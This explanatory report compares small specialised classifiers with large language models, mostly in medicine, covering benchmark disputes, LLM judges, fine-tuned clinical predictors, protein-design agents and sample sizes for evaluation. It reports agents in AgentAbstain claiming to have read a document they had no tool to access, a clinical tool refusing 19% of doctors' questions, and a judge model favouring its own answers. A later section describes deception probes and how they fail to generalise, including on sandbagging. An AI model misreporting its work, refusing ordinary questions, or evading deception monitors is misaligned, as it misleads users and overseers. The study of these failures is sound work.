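Even on text, which should favour language models, small classifiers have often done better when they had enough labelled examples. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) trained small models on increasingly large sets of examples until the models matched general ones such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. This took about 100 examples on average, but the number varied enormously. The table shows some of the results for BERT and a closely related model.

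| Task | Labels | Examples needed to match a general model given instructions only | Examples needed if the general model also sees a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of encyclopedia entries | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| Topics of news stories | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |

Small models also vary from one training run to the next. To be fairly sure of beating the language model despite this variation, developers needed two to three times as many examples on average. Current language models are much better than the ones in this test, so these numbers are outdated, and the break-even points have probably risen.

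Small classifiers still outperform large language models in some recent tests. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a system that sorts patients' online requests. A version of BERT with about 100 million parameters, trained on the hospital's own requests, beat two much larger language models that had no such training. One of them, HuatuoGPT-II, specialises in medicine, but its medical knowledge helped little because the task was to follow the hospital's own administrative rules. Neither larger model was among the leading ones of its time, so the result doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do, especially if its instructions included the hospital's rules.

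*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, Google's medical model for text and images, beat much larger general-purpose models on medical image tasks. Its smallest version also cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive rival. But MedGemma is a language model with medical training, so the result doesn't show how a general chatbot would compare with a dedicated detector such as Transpara. A fair test would give both the same mammograms, with follow-up like that in the MASAI trial.

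### The dispute over medical question-answering tools

The best-known comparison of 2026 tested general-purpose language models against two clinical tools that are also built on language models, though it is often described as a defeat for specialist AI. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in June, compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer doctors' questions with the help of medical literature. The researchers, from NYU Langone Health in New York, changed the paper's original title after a peer reviewer objected that it could make readers think the clinical tools weren't LLMs.

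The study had three stages. The first used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, from a public test called MedQA. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, a public test by OpenAI that scores answers against doctors' criteria. For the third, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, a news report on the study, gives the scores:

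| | MedQA | HealthBench | Clinicians' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The general-purpose models and the clinical tools differed more clearly in the other two stages. All twelve doctors rated the general-purpose models higher on average than the clinical tools. Their ratings showed no significant difference in harmful or invented content, though 100 questions are too few to detect rare dangers. UpToDate Expert AI also refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models.

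Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge, because its lowest score was for clarity. Their supplementary data only partly support this. Doctors commenting on OpenEvidence's low-scoring answers complained of disorganised writing 13 times, but also of incomplete content 15 times and missing safety information 12 times. For Gemini, the figures were 0, 4 and 2. The comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

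The peer reviewers' main objection was that the general-purpose models might have seen the public questions during training (contamination). The first version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only the two public tests, so the researchers responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. This answers the objection for the third stage but not for the two public tests. HealthBench has a further problem because the three general-purpose models being compared also scored the answers. One reviewer wanted the doctors' ratings to be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

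Another objection was unequal access. The researchers sent questions to the general-purpose models through programming interfaces but typed them into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions or length limits might have affected the answers. They replied that the clinical tools offered no public programming interface, and that doctors use the websites anyway. The reply is reasonable for a hospital choosing between products as they are sold, but the comparison doesn't show whether the medical specialisation itself helped or hurt.

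The companies' criticism was harsher. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the institution and the journal required. UpToDate complained that the study had a small sample and that others couldn't reproduce it, since the researchers had released only some of the clinicians' questions. Withholding the rest protects them from contamination but makes the result harder to check.

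If there was a conflict of interest, that would be a reason to repeat the study independently, but it wouldn't change the ratings of doctors who didn't know whose answers they were reading.

A later study got the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers calculated a net score for each:

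Net score = (wins − losses) / comparisons

OpenEvidence scored +25% for accuracy, Claude and Gemini about −2% each, and GPT-5.5 −21%. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easy its answers were to check.

This study has its own weaknesses. OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the doctors, although none of the study's authors works for the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only about 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. These doctors favoured OpenEvidence's answers more strongly, but doctors without accounts also preferred them.

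The questions in each study also came from users of the kind of system that performed better. The NYU clinicians had been asking a version of GPT, and the 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's own platform. Doctors may take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a doctor who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

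The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence won on those too, with a net accuracy score of +14%, although it lost badly on HealthBench in the NYU study. The two studies used different versions of OpenEvidence and different scoring methods, and Feng and colleagues accessed it through a programming interface rather than the website. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

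HealthBench scores from a panel of language models are weak evidence of what doctors would prefer. Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The models mostly agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems very differently, and GPT-5.5 noticeably favored its own answers.

Neither study is enough to decide which product a hospital should buy, and a ranking can go out of date within months. By September, OpenEvidence had a new model, Darwin, with a perfect score on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). A perfect score on public questions could come partly from memorization, so it is weak evidence of how well Darwin would answer the clinicians' questions. Both studies also measured doctors' opinions of the answers, not whether patients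 did better.

### What predicts the winner

Training for the task seems to matter most, at least for patient records. The TRIAGE results separate the effect of training from that of using a larger model. On hospital deaths, GPT-5.1 scored 22.6 points more than the untrained Qwen3-4B, but training a Qwen3-4B raised its score by 32.3 points. On sepsis, the larger model scored 4.3 points more, while training added 48.8. The comparison isn't exact, because the trained model was built from an earlier version of Qwen3-4B than the untrained one, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

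Conventional models beat untrained language models on tables of measurements, but after training, a small language model matched the specialist networks on the same measurements. The type of data therefore matters less than the first result suggests, and language models are not necessarily bad with numbers. An untrained model may lack information about how those measurements relate to the outcome in a particular set of patients. It does best when published knowledge covers most of what the task needs, as with typical cancer survival, and worst when the answer depends on local patterns or rules, as with readmissions or a hospital's request categories. This explanation fits the studies here, though none of them set out to test it.

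If that is right, the value of labelled data depends on how much the task differs from what people have already written about. A small model may learn a company's own categories from a few dozen examples, but it may not beat a current language model at telling praise from complaint even after training on thousands. A hospital with years of sepsis records has good reason to train a model on them, and doing so matters more than the choice between a conventional model and a language model.

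The effect of a model's age is harder to isolate. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical language models did no better than several general-purpose ones. The models also differed in age and size, so the researchers warn against concluding that medical training doesn't work. The same problem affects any comparison between a new general-purpose model and a product built on an older one.

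The column in Communications of the ACM is right about many untrained chatbots, but it is wrong to treat the feedback loop as decisive. TRIAGE's model writes several paragraphs before it gives a score, feeding each word back into its input, and still ranks patients about as well as the specialist networks.

None of these studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Researchers could repeat the P19 sepsis test with both models, since P19's licence allowed the use of GPT-5.1. They would also need data from some new patients, because P19 has been public since 2019 and a current model may have been trained on it.

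## Systems on the border between language models and narrow tools

TRIAGE produces a language model that does a classifier's job, since its main output is a risk score. Many newer systems mix the two kinds, so knowing that a product "uses an LLM" isn't enough to decide how to judge it. A hospital can count the errors of a narrow system such as Epic's sepsis score because the system's inputs come from a known population, it can return only certain outputs, it stays the same until someone updates it, and researchers can compare its outputs with accepted answers. Systems on the border have only some of these properties.

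### Language models that choose from a few labels

The quickest way to build a classifier is now to write a prompt. Without any training data, a company can tell an LLM to answer every customer message with "complaint", "praise" or "other". Because only three answers are possible, the company can label a few hundred messages by hand and calculate sensitivity and specificity as for any other classifier. But the results hold only for that prompt and model version, so adding even one sentence to the prompt calls for a new test.

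Developers use LLMs to grade other models' answers. The grader, or judge, reads a question, an answer and a criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The ground truth is a person's verdict on the same answer. People disagree about such verdicts, so a fair standard is for the judge to agree with people as often as they agree with one another.

Judges can come close to that standard. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by chatbots, an LLM judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

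κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people, though the comparison covered only 90 responses.

An LLM judge that usually agrees with people can still be biased. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%, so the judge underestimated GPT-4o's acceptance rate by about ten percentage points.

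In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a much larger test, with 5,003 verdicts from nine human-labelled datasets. They compared three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and can't write text. The Decider falls between a language model and a narrow tool, because Perplexity made it by fine-tuning a language model, Qwen3.8-27B.

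Seven of the sets used ordered levels, such as marks out of five. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. On six of the seven, Jev and all three LLM judges also gave lower average marks than people did, and they were harshest on essays by learners of English. People put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the LLM judges put more than about 4% there. Part of this gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the averaged human ratings fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' written criteria. If so, better criteria would help, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test this.

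On some sets of answers, LLM judges did little or no better than a trivial rule. On one set of long answers, the judges matched the human labels 65% to 72% of the time, while a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched them 68% of the time. On another set, giving every answer the same predetermined marks was right 60% of the time, more often than any of the three LLM judges.

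The decision models did about as well as the LLM judges at a small fraction of the cost. Jev was significantly better in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in four. Despite their different design, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts on Jev's most confident errors. Unrelated errors would have produced about half as many matches. Letting a decision model answer first and passing its doubtful cases to an LLM often cut costs by more than half. When the LLM was one of the three inexpensive ones, this never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge.

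The judges' verdicts also varied between runs. When the researchers gave Luna the same 82 items twice, it returned the same verdict on 71. Most of their requests used undated model names, so someone who repeats the study under those names may test different models. The Decider gave identical answers in two runs a few minutes apart. Its weights are public, so anyone can keep a fixed copy.

Even a fixed copy of a model is reliable only for the kind of material it has been tested on. *BenGER* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade solutions to German legal problems. The model passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models. This evidence is tentative because the study had only five reviewers. Developers mostly use LLM judges on text by other models, so a judge's good agreement with teachers on students'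 essays could be misleading.

### Language models trained for one kind of prediction

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters as well as its instructions. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to forecast what would happen to hospital patients. They took notes on 702 admissions from a single medical centre's research database and cut each record at a random moment before the patient went home. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the earlier notes and wrote yes-or-no questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. In a separate step, it used the later notes to answer them. This produced 6,900 questions with answers, and the researchers kept 500 of them for testing.

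During training, the model output a probability for each event. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the outcome, the same rule developers use to train LLMs to predict text. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | AUROC | Events among the 50 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 24.8% for every question | 0.200 | 0.026 | 0.50 | Not applicable |
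| gpt-oss-120b before training | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.70 | 32 |
| GPT-5, not trained for the task | 0.146 | 0.042 | 0.80 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 42 |

(The last column and the first row's calibration error follow from the published scores by arithmetic.)

Scoring the model as a classifier reveals poor forecasts that its prose would hide. Before training, gpt-oss-120b could write a plausible paragraph about each patient, but its Brier score was no better than that of a program that always gives 24.8%. Its AUROC shows that it could rank the risks to some extent, so the main fault was in its probabilities. A hospital could use the same scores to compare the model with a conventional one, or to choose an alert threshold. Turtel and colleagues also had Gemini compare the written reasoning in 50 pairs of answers, and it preferred the trained model's overall in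 84% of them. This is much weaker evidence than these scores, because a persuasive explanation can still lead to a bad forecast.

On this evidence, training made the open model as good as GPT-5 but not better. Their Brier scores differed by 0.0004, and the 500 test questions probably came from only about 50 admissions. The study also didn't test a conventional model such as GRU-D, so it doesn't show that the task needed a language model.

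The fine-tuned model has a fixed output format and can be kept at a fixed version, but its ground-truth labels come from one language model's reading of the notes. If a patient received a transfusion and nobody recorded it, the label may be wrong. The researchers also dropped questions that the later notes couldn't settle, but a doctor asking a question doesn't know whether later notes will settle it. The model accepts any yes-or-no question, so its calibration error is an average over questions about transfusions, deaths and many other events, and may be different for questions about dialysis alone.

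Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, kept the task narrower by fine-tuning small medical language models to predict five set outcomes from one clinical note, with a classifier on top that returns only a number. Fine-tuning often makes such models overconfident, so they added a training step that pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the rate among similar patients. For BioGPT's predictions of death within 30 days, this cut the Brier score from 0.064 to 0.038 and barely changed the AUROC. But the AUROC for predicting whether an intensive care stay would exceed one day was below 0.6 with or without the extra step. Because the system has nearly all the properties of a conventional classifier, it was easy to see that this prediction is close to useless.

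### Language models that run specialist models

An LLM can also pass part of a job to a specialist model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6.2 had designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), GPT-6.2 worked out the three-dimensional shapes using reasoning and ordinary code. A specialist model called SolubleMPNN then chose the amino acid sequences, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, helped select which candidates to make. A laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

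The 10.9% measures the whole chain of models, so it is hard to say how much GPT-6.2 contributed. If only 2% of the raw designs would bind, and a filter keeps 80% of those and 10% of the rest, then 14% of the designs that reach the laboratory will bind, mostly because of the filter. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, researchers would have to put shapes from another source through the same later steps. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model that generates protein shapes, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

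Results also varied widely between targets. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA, so a laboratory with a new target couldn't assume it would match the average of about one success in nine designs. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, since a protein can attach to its target without doing anything useful.

GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes itself, whereas Anthropic's models used specialist tools for that step. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview chose where on each target to attach a protein, then installed and ran open-source design models. Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing which model had produced each one or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. The rate was 49% among the designs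 Claude had ranked first for each target, so its ranking helped predict which designs would bind.

The 27% and the 10.9% come from different sets of targets and different laboratory methods, so they don't show that Claude is the better designer. Claude also had a prompt of about 16,000 words, which the team revised over several trial runs and then froze. One instruction was to check that its scoring method recognised proteins already known to bind each target before relying on it to score new ones. Someone who gave Claude the same tools without those instructions might get very different results.

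Laboratory tests can catch a bad design whatever caused it, but most agents' answers go straight to a user, who may assume that an answer is reliable because the tool behind it is. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that used an established water-chemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. When the software saved the simulator's long reports to files instead of pasting them into the conversation, the agents calculated the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. The simulator worked correctly, and the error arose between its output and the agent's reply.

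An agent may also misstate where an answer came from. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required agents to read a student's financial aid application, but the researchers had removed the tool for doing so. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash used other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. Five other models declined to do this. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a less obvious error, in which a tool returns part of the evidence and the agent treats it as complete. An agent that passed on an AlphaFold structure without its confidence scores would similarly mislead a biologist.

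Agents also rely too much on faulty tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with tools that sometimes returned plausible but false results. With web search, the models adopted the false result 68% of the time, often on questions they had answered correctly without any tool. Telling them to verify the tools' results reduced the problem.

Tools still help on balance in some tests. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) attributes 708 corrected answers and 250 new errors to tool use across eleven models. But a tool's accuracy is a poor estimate of the agent's. If a tool is right 95% of the time and the agent uses its correct outputs properly 90% of the time, the final answer is right about 86% of the time, or more if the agent catches some of the tool's mistakes.

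### Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

Some classifiers take the inside of a language model as their input. As an LLM processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, researchers collect responses with known labels, such as honest and deceptive, and record the activations from one layer. They then fit a simple formula:

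probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each number in it, and b shifts the result up or down. Training chooses w and b. The probe is a small, deterministic classifier with a fixed output, and running it on every reply takes little compute. But it depends on the LLM it was built for. If the developer updates that LLM, the activations can change, and the probe needs a new test and probably new weights.

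A probe can also learn the wrong cue, as the pneumonia network did when it learned to tell hospitals apart. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B either deceived someone or didn't. They then tested it on three other datasets, two about a simulated trader who hides insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the trading datasets but 0.606 on sandbagging, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one only about 61% of the time.

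Probes trained on the new datasets themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the necessary information. The original probe had apparently relied on features peculiar to the role-playing examples. To find more general features, Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions along which the activations varied most. They had a language model describe each direction from example responses and rate how well that direction would carry over to other settings. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

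Even these scores may overstate how well the probe works. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and the researchers left out those it labelled ambiguous, which a monitor in real use would still have to classify. AUROC also doesn't show whether an alarm threshold chosen on one dataset would work on another. The experiment used one small, old model, so probes on current models could do better or worse.

Another method learns the features before anyone names them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each list of activations h from a large dictionary of patterns dᵢ, using as few of them as it can. A common version minimises:

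‖h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of pattern i. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers, or another language model, then read the passages that activate a pattern most strongly and give it a name such as "deception". Training uses no labels, so the name is a guess about what the pattern responds to. Before using the pattern as a detector, someone has to test it on labelled examples, including some from settings unlike those of the passages used to name it.

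### Properties that matter more than the label "LLM"

All these systems contain a language model or depend on one, but they differ greatly in how well anyone can measure their errors.

| | Known input population | Fixed outputs | Frozen version | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Only if tested on the kind of answers it grades | Yes | Often not | Human verdicts, which vary |
| Fine-tuned clinical predictor | One centre's patients, but open-ended questions | Yes | Possible | Another model's reading of later notes |
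| LLM that runs protein models | No, users can name any target | No | Only if the LLM, prompt and tools all stay fixed | Laboratory measurements |
| Probe for deception | Only for responses like those in its tests | Yes | Only while the underlying LLM stays the same | Labels that are hard to obtain |

The four properties are better guides than the label because each affects whether an old test result still applies. If the input population changes, as it did for the judge of legal answers and the deception probe, the measured error rate may be wrong. A fixed set of outputs makes errors easy to count. If the version is frozen, last month's test was run on the same system that is in use today.

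Ground truth matters most because it lets people compensate when the other properties are missing. A hospital with reliable records of patient outcomes can retest a model after every update and on every new group of patients. Without those records, keeping the version and outputs fixed only means that the system repeats the same errors and nobody can measure them.

Users know the label, though, and can seldom observe these properties. A patient may learn that a hospital uses a chatbot but not which version, what its instructions are or whether anyone tested it on similar patients. Even specialists have this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't be sure that a model name would refer to the same model a week later, and Jev's maker hasn't disclosed what it trained Jev on. The label also carries some information, since a product built on an LLM is more likely than a sepsis score to accept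 any input and to change without notice.

The label is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone with nothing else to go on. But it doesn't distinguish the Decider, which returns fixed categories from a model that anyone can download and keep, from an agent that can rewrite its plan at every step. Users can also observe a little more than the objection implies. They can see whether a system returns one of a few categories or free text, and they often know whether they could check its answer another way. The hospital is in a much better position than the patient because it can ask the supplier which version it is buying and refuse to buy if the supplier won't say.

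## What evidence each kind of system needs before it is trusted

A hospital that knows which version of a system it is buying still has to decide which tests to ask for. Wang and colleagues argue that this is much easier for a task-specific system. Its tests have an evident target, because evaluators can measure how well it does the one task developers trained it for. They have a bounded scope, because evaluators can define the inputs the system will receive. They are also reproducible, because other people can check the results using the same inputs, outputs and metrics. Developers train a general-purpose model to learn patterns in text rather than to do a particular job, so Wang and colleagues say that its tests have none of these three properties.

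That is a good argument against judging a base model by itself, but it fits the products that hospitals buy less well.

### How far the three properties hold

A sepsis score has a clear target only in that its developers know which label they trained it to match. That label may not be what doctors care about, and the score's measured accuracy in Boston depended on which definition of sepsis the researchers used. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, note that the accepted answers in medical studies range from diagnosis codes already in the chart to the consensus of an expert panel. Some language-model tasks have a clearer target than sepsis does. For example, nobody needs a panel to decide whether a model copied the right potassium result from a laboratory report.

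Scope depends partly on how an organisation sets a product up. Suppose the hospital removes the chat box and gives doctors a single button that summarises the current patient's chart. The LLM now has one task and receives charts from a known population. Charts are more varied than the sepsis score's fixed list of measurements, but the hospital can test the LLM on a random sample of them. A hospital can also widen the scope of a narrow system, for instance by starting to use a score on cancer wards where nobody has tested it.

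An LLM's error rate can be reproducible even when its wording varies. If a fixed version makes a serious mistake in 5% of chart summaries, two evaluators who each test it on 3,000 randomly chosen charts will usually get error rates within about one percentage point of each other. Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test of Epic's sepsis score, because the patient records are private and each hospital can retrain its own version.

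Wang and colleagues accept that testing task-specific systems has its own difficulties. But they treat an LLM fine-tuned for one prediction as general-purpose for every point in their paper. That seems wrong for evaluation, because the developers of CURA, the fine-tuned medical system described earlier, could test it much as they would test any classifier.

They also argue, more usefully, that nobody can test a base model once for all its users. Its behaviour depends on its instructions, its fine-tuning and the people around it, so some harms appear only when the model is combined with a particular application. The hospital should therefore test the model and application together.

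### The sequence for a task-specific system

Developers start with a test on held-out cases, each of which should contain only what was known at the time of the prediction. McKinney and colleagues warn, for example, against testing a sepsis model on records that include antibiotics doctors gave after the prediction. They also recommend using consecutive patients rather than hand-picked ones, so that the test includes people whose symptoms were unclear.

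The next step is external validation, which tests the system on data from places, times or people not used to build it. This step exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut. Success at one outside hospital is still limited evidence that a system will work at another, as the widely varying results for Epic's first sepsis model showed.

The evaluator should fix the alert threshold before seeing the final results, because a threshold chosen afterwards will look better than it is. If a hospital wants to catch 80% of sepsis cases and picks the threshold that catches 40 of the 50 in its sample, that threshold could plausibly catch between 66% and 90% of cases in new patients. The hospital needs to test the threshold on a second group of patients to find out how well it works.

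Evaluators should also name in advance the subgroups they will examine, usually defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Anyone who searches through dozens of groups afterwards will probably find one that looks bad by chance. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points takes around 250 sepsis cases in each subgroup. At Boston's base rate of 2.9%, a subgroup would need about 8,600 hospital visits to produce that many cases. If the subgroup makes up 5% of patients, that requires about 170,000 visits across all patients. Many hospitals would have to pool their records or accept a wide margin of error for small groups.

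All of this can be done with old records. A prospective test runs the system on current patients, at first without showing staff the output. This can expose practical faults, such as laboratory results that reach the software too late to be useful. A randomised trial then compares care with and without the system, because even an accurate alert does no good if nurses ignore it.

Choosing an outcome for such a trial is awkward. If patients get antibiotics sooner, the alert is a likely cause, but earlier treatment isn't always better. Deaths matter more, but they have so many other causes that a trial needs far more patients to detect a difference.

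After the launch, the hospital has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the records or the system's accuracy. Suppose it sees 40 sepsis cases a month and the score's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The score would catch about 28 cases a month instead of 32, a difference within normal monthly variation. After four months, it would have missed about 16 more cases than expected, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

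The alerts can also distort the records the hospital uses to check them. If a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment prevents sepsis, the chart will show an alert with no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. One remedy is to have doctors review a random sample of charts, including those of patients who never set off an alert.

Few systems need the whole sequence. The detector that suggested possible geoglyphs in Nazca did not need a randomised trial, because archaeologists checked its suggestions and a wrong one did little harm.

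### What to add for a language model

An LLM product needs the same sequence and several further tests, though the threshold step doesn't apply if the product returns no score. The evaluator should test the whole product, including the standing instructions, the search step and the screen where doctors read the result. Testing the model alone would not reveal, for example, that the search step had missed the page listing an allergy.

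McKinney and colleagues recommend running each case several times on a locked version of the model with constant settings. They also suggest sending each case as a fresh request, so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. But doctors may ask a chatbot several questions in one conversation, so if the product keeps the conversation's history, some of the tests should too. The evaluator should also reword the requests, ideally as the hospital's own doctors phrase them.

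Free text takes more work to grade. The tools ACUEval and VeriFact split a summary into individual statements and check each one against the source. That can catch an invented diagnosis but not a missing allergy, because an omitted allergy leaves no statement to check. Evaluators therefore also need a list of facts each summary must include.

They should then grade errors by severity. In one hospital project that McKinney and colleagues describe, doctors reviewed AI-written discharge summaries and recorded the type of each error, how severe the harm could be and how likely it was.

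A model's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for grading the answer. McKinney and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cut short a model's written reasoning or inserted errors into it, and the final answer often stayed the same.

Tests with real users are essential if the public will use the product. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who consulted chatbots were much worse at naming a relevant condition than the same chatbots were alone, partly because they left out important symptoms. Some developers use actors or a second LLM to play the patient, which is cheaper. But a simulated patient who reports every symptom would hide the main problem Bean and colleagues found, so developers need to check that simulated users behave like real ones.

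The hospital should repeat its tests whenever anyone changes the model, the instructions or the search tool. It can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same cases and comparing the grades. Suppose 40 of 3,000 cases get worse grades and 20 get better ones. If the update made no real difference, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But staff who keep adjusting the instructions to fix failures on the same 3,000 cases will gradually fit the product to those cases, so the hospital should add new ones regularly.

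### How many cases are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that a system never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,700 cases, and if two occur, about 6,300.

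Suppose staff use a chatbot for twenty jobs, such as summarising charts, drafting letters and checking drug interactions. Bounding the failure rate separately for each job takes about 3,000 cases per job, or 60,000 in total. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, checking the cases for one job takes 250 hours, and checking all twenty takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

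Spreading 3,000 cases across the twenty jobs would bound only the average failure rate for that mix. Each job would get 150 cases, and even if none failed, the job's failure rate could be as high as 2%.

Even 60,000 cases may not be enough. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with twenty bounds there is a good chance that at least one is. To be 95% confident in all twenty at once, the hospital would need about 6,000 cases per job, or 120,000 in total.

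Good systems can also fail such a strict test through bad luck. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 cases has a tenth of the failure rate the hospital allows, yet it has only a 74% chance of handling 3,000 cases without a failure. Its chance of passing on all twenty jobs is about 1 in 400. A sensible plan would use larger samples and allow a few failures.

Most hospitals can't test this many cases, but they can reduce the number needed by permitting fewer uses. They can also accept a looser bound where someone will check the output. A bound of 1 in 100 requires only 300 cases, which may be enough for draft letters that a doctor reads before signing.

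Repeated runs don't count as new cases. A model that summarises 300 charts ten times each produces 3,000 summaries. But if failures depend mainly on the chart, the evidence is closer to that from 300 cases, so the bound on the failure rate is about 1% rather than 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the test cases represent real use, which is especially hard to guarantee for LLMs.

### Questions that the model has already seen

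A test is not representative if its answers were in the model's training data. The best-known recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024 and that companies widely used to advertise new models. Each problem comes from a public software project whose programmers have already solved it. A model has to write its own solution and pass tests it can't see.

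OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of the company's older models didn't consistently solve, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, the tests for one problem required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so the tests rejected many correct solutions.

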